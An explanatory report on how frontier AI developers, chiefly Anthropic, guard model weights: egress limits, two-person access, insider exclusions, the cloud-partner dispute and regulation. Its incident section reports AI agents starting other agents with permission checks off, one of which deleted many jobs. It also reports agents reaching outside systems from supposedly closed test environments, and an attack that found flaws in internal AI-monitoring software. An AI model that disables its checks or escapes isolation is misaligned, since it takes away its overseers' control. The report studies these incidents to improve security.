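By late 2026, customers were routinely using frontier models through vetted interfaces. It is harder to find out what developers do about their own staff, their research machines and the partners that host copies of their weights. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published fairly detailed accounts, and most of it is the company's own description of its practices.

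### Anthropic's measures of May 2025

Anthropic uses its own AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose names are easily confused with RAND's. ASL-3 combines safeguards against misuse with protection for the weights. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out a model significantly helping someone with basic scientific training to make a weapon of mass destruction. The policy behind ASL-3, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), lists RAND's 2024 report among the guidance to follow where appropriate.

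Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls and describes four of them in some detail:

- Output limits, which Anthropic calls egress bandwidth controls, apply to the environments that hold the weights.
- An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.
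- Staff devices block software that isn't on an approved list.
- Changes to the most sensitive code need cryptographic signatures, and some need extra reviews.

Only the output limit directly matches one of RAND's arrangements. The two-person rule controls who gets access and for how long, but it doesn't limit what an approved person can copy. If nothing else limits the output, even a short period of access is long enough to steal the weights.

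Anthropic's code review is looser than RAND's rule, which requires two approvals for every update. Anthropic required additional reviews on some changes and used Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. Some exceptions to its controls evidently existed, because it listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work.

### An output limit without a number

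Anthropic called its output limits preliminary and experimental. It expected eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. Setting limits had already forced staff to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, which helped them detect and respond to attacks.

That goal could allow far more output than RAND's figures. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". Suppose a model takes up 2 TB, a thief needs a tenth of it (200 GB), and the security team takes a week to notice and stop a theft. A limit of about 28 GB a day would then be just low enough to keep the thief from getting what they need. RAND's 1 percent a year, applied to 200 GB, would allow 2 GB a year, about 5,000 times less.

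The looser limit may be the best a busy public service can manage, but a research machine could work under a much stricter one. Anthropic's 2025 report doesn't say whether the two have different limits, and it gives no figure for either. Anthropic may have good reason to keep the figures secret, since a thief could use them to stay just below the rate that sets off an alarm. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether the limit would delay a theft by hours or by years.

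Anthropic has also considered the other two arrangements. According to the policy history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), it planned in October 2024 to give researchers user-friendly tools "without direct access to model weights", which is close to RAND's idea of a vetted interface for staff. The plan was explicitly non-binding, and the tools don't appear among the main controls in the 2025 report or in a list of ten published in February 2026. Both lists are selective, so the tools may well exist.

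Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, and saw output limits as a step in that direction. The 2025 policy also allowed the company to store a model's weights on a single-purpose isolated network as a stopgap, if the model turned out to need ASL-3 protection before the company was ready. If no stopgap was enough, Anthropic would delete the weights.

### Whom the measures are meant to stop

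The policy of May 2025 is unusually specific about which attackers ASL-3 security covers.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and original methods of attack |
| Corporate espionage teams | |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
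| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

The last row matters most here because SL3 must protect against a dishonest researcher with a valid password. ASL-3 excludes that threat, so it is a weaker commitment than SL3 against insiders. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies at roughly SL3 overall. That rating overstates what Anthropic has promised about insiders, though it may be a fair estimate of the companies' defences against criminals.

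Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated ASL-3, and called the change a minor revision of a footnote. Under the new wording, the promise no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic still has to protect those employees' accounts, because the policy covers criminal groups, and such a group can take over one of their laptops. The two-person rule should help, because the thief would also have to deceive or compromise a colleague. An output limit helps even if the thief succeeds in doing that.

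### The dispute over cloud partners

Anthropic's models also run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that this probably breached the company's own policy.

Anthropic promised in its policy to protect strongly against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka saw no exception for teams at the companies that host the weights. He argued that such a team, with a senior executive's support, could alter the access records or divert a new server to a different machine. Once the team had unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude, it could probably extract the weights without much difficulty. Habryka objected that Anthropic wasn't doing what it had promised, though he didn't think it was being especially reckless. He estimated about a 6 percent chance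 that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every environment where the models ran, including the cloud, and that the company had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered that the policy didn't cover Habryka's scenario, because its May 2025 revision had excluded sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

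The next dispute was over whether an executive at Google can be an "insider" at Anthropic. Habryka said nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He thought the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access, and expected most of the excluded people to be Anthropic's own staff. He promised to push for clearer wording. He later explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy referred more broadly to access to the systems that process them.

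Habryka's argument about the wording seems stronger, since the policy's list of covered attackers refers to "internal employees". In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still claimed to protect the weights against corporate espionage and still excluded insiders with access, but it didn't say whether a host's staff count as insiders.

Whether a host could take the weights is a separate, technical question. A commenter pointed out that Amazon's Nitro system gives even Amazon's most privileged staff no way to read customers' data, and that the security company NCC Group had examined this claim and found no gaps. Habryka replied that such protections rarely survive unlimited access to the hardware. The cheap physical attacks of 2025 on Intel and AMD processors support his point, although they don't show that anyone could carry out such an attack unnoticed in a working data centre. Cloud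 companies also have a strong incentive not to steal a customer's model, because getting caught would give their other customers good reason to leave.

The 2025 report requires hosting partners to have equivalent security. Its examples include access approval, audit logs, separation from other systems and protection against insiders, but not output limits. If output limits don't apply at partners' sites, a thief could avoid Anthropic's limits by attacking a partner's copy.

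### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft, if a model passed a certain level of capability. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The risk report published with the new version calls the old lists of required controls "overly rigid". It keeps the ASL-3 goal of high protection against most attackers who want to steal the weights, and lists the controls Anthropic uses to pursue that goal.

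A company that commits to a particular control may have to keep it after finding a better one. But a fixed list of controls lets outsiders check whether the company has done what it promised, which is much harder with a general goal.

The ten controls in the February report include the output limits and the two-person rule. Some others would make a stolen password less useful:

- Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that contain the weights.
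- Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations.
- Privileged users of its cloud systems have to log in again every hour.
- Technical rules stop anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the protected area.

These sensible measures mostly keep intruders out or confine the weights to known places. Except for the output limits, they do little to restrict what an authorised program can send through a permitted connection.

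The new policy also comes with a public list of goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* mentions one to launch ambitious research projects aimed at "unprecedented levels of security", and notes that Anthropic said missing its goals would reflect poorly on it. By April, Anthropic reported that it had launched the projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The later goals will be more informative, because launching a project is easier than finishing it. The policy keeps changing, and had reached Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July.

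In August, Anthropic published a second risk report. According to an independent blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it again lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether the output limits have an important exception.

According to the same summary, Anthropic acknowledges that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders or from states that use new chains of zero-day attacks. It expects protection to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and because AI models are improving faster than defences. If a company blocks distillation and checks its customers more carefully, someone who wants the model without its safeguards also has more reason to steal the weights.

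### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic runs some models in isolation from the public internet. It says Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance and have to work inside accredited networks.

As of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor use of the model, an expected drawback of an isolated deployment. The version it offered was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, when its best model was Opus 4.6, so a theft would have harmed Anthropic somewhat less than losing its newest weights.

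### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic holds several standard security certifications that require audits. Outside auditors also examined an early design of its ASL-3 controls and, according to Anthropic, suggested important improvements. The company's report doesn't include their findings. A certification is useful because it usually shows that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but it doesn't show that a skilled thief would fail.

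Evaluators at METR have seen more than the public. Anthropic gave them an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might take harmful actions by itself, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The unredacted report has a section on weight security but is mainly about the model's behaviour. Reading about an output limit is also much weaker evidence of whether it works than trying to get data past it.

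METR has done that kind of practical test on a related system, the software that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the software and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. Outsiders would learn far more from a similar attack on the output limits than from another list of controls. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could ask for such a test. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

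An incident at Anthropic shows why monitoring needs this kind of test. The company wasn't logging one employee's use of AI when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared, but someone quietly copying data would leave no such obvious sign. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

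In another incident, a vetted interface limited the damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. The contractors hadn't reached the weights, so they had no copy to keep using afterwards.

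Claims of isolation need testing too. In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems from test environments that people thought were closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own cases to a misconfiguration, and a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar says the earliest of these went undetected for about three months. The environments didn't store model weights, but the same kind of mistake could open a connection to a system that does.

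### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a research network where several people had to approve access to the storage that held the weights. The network could send data only to a list of approved destinations on the internet. Unlike RAND's output limit, this list doesn't restrict how much data leaves, so it wouldn't slow a thief who found a way to use an approved destination, such as a cloud service that many companies share.

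A month earlier, OpenAI had called for networks on which AI systems could work offline, and for confidential computing on GPUs. Both statements are more than two years old, so they are poor evidence of how the company protects its newest models.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. RAND's three arrangements start at SL3, so the framework may not call for any of them even for a model that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. These are also recommendations, and don't show what security Google has already built.

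Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 would restrict access to the company's most dangerous models to a small group and protect the models against hacking and theft. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 sets a goal of security that would stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state. Neither document specifies what researchers may do with the weights or how much data may leave the machines that hold them.

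### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter comes close to requiring two of RAND's arrangements, although it doesn't use RAND's names. Under it, developers should have a security team review any software interface that can reach unreleased weights, and should make such interfaces harder to steal through, for example by limiting the rate of output. They should also restrict how many people have access by any less protected route, and use confidential computing where appropriate. The chapter doesn't require an air gap, and a company may choose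 different measures if they achieve the same objectives.

The Code sets no number for the output limit, so a company could comply with a very loose limit. METR (2025) has written an example company safety framework, based mainly on this chapter, that any developer may copy. It can help a company write its policy, but someone still has to choose the limit.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. It is useful that the law explicitly covers insiders, but it doesn't specify how capable an insider the measures must stop, and it doesn't mention any of the three arrangements.

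The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a theft of weights as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft might therefore have no duty under that clause to tell the state until someone had been hurt, when a warning would be much less useful.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. Under either law, a company could probably let its researchers read the weights directly, as long as it hadn't promised otherwise in its published framework.
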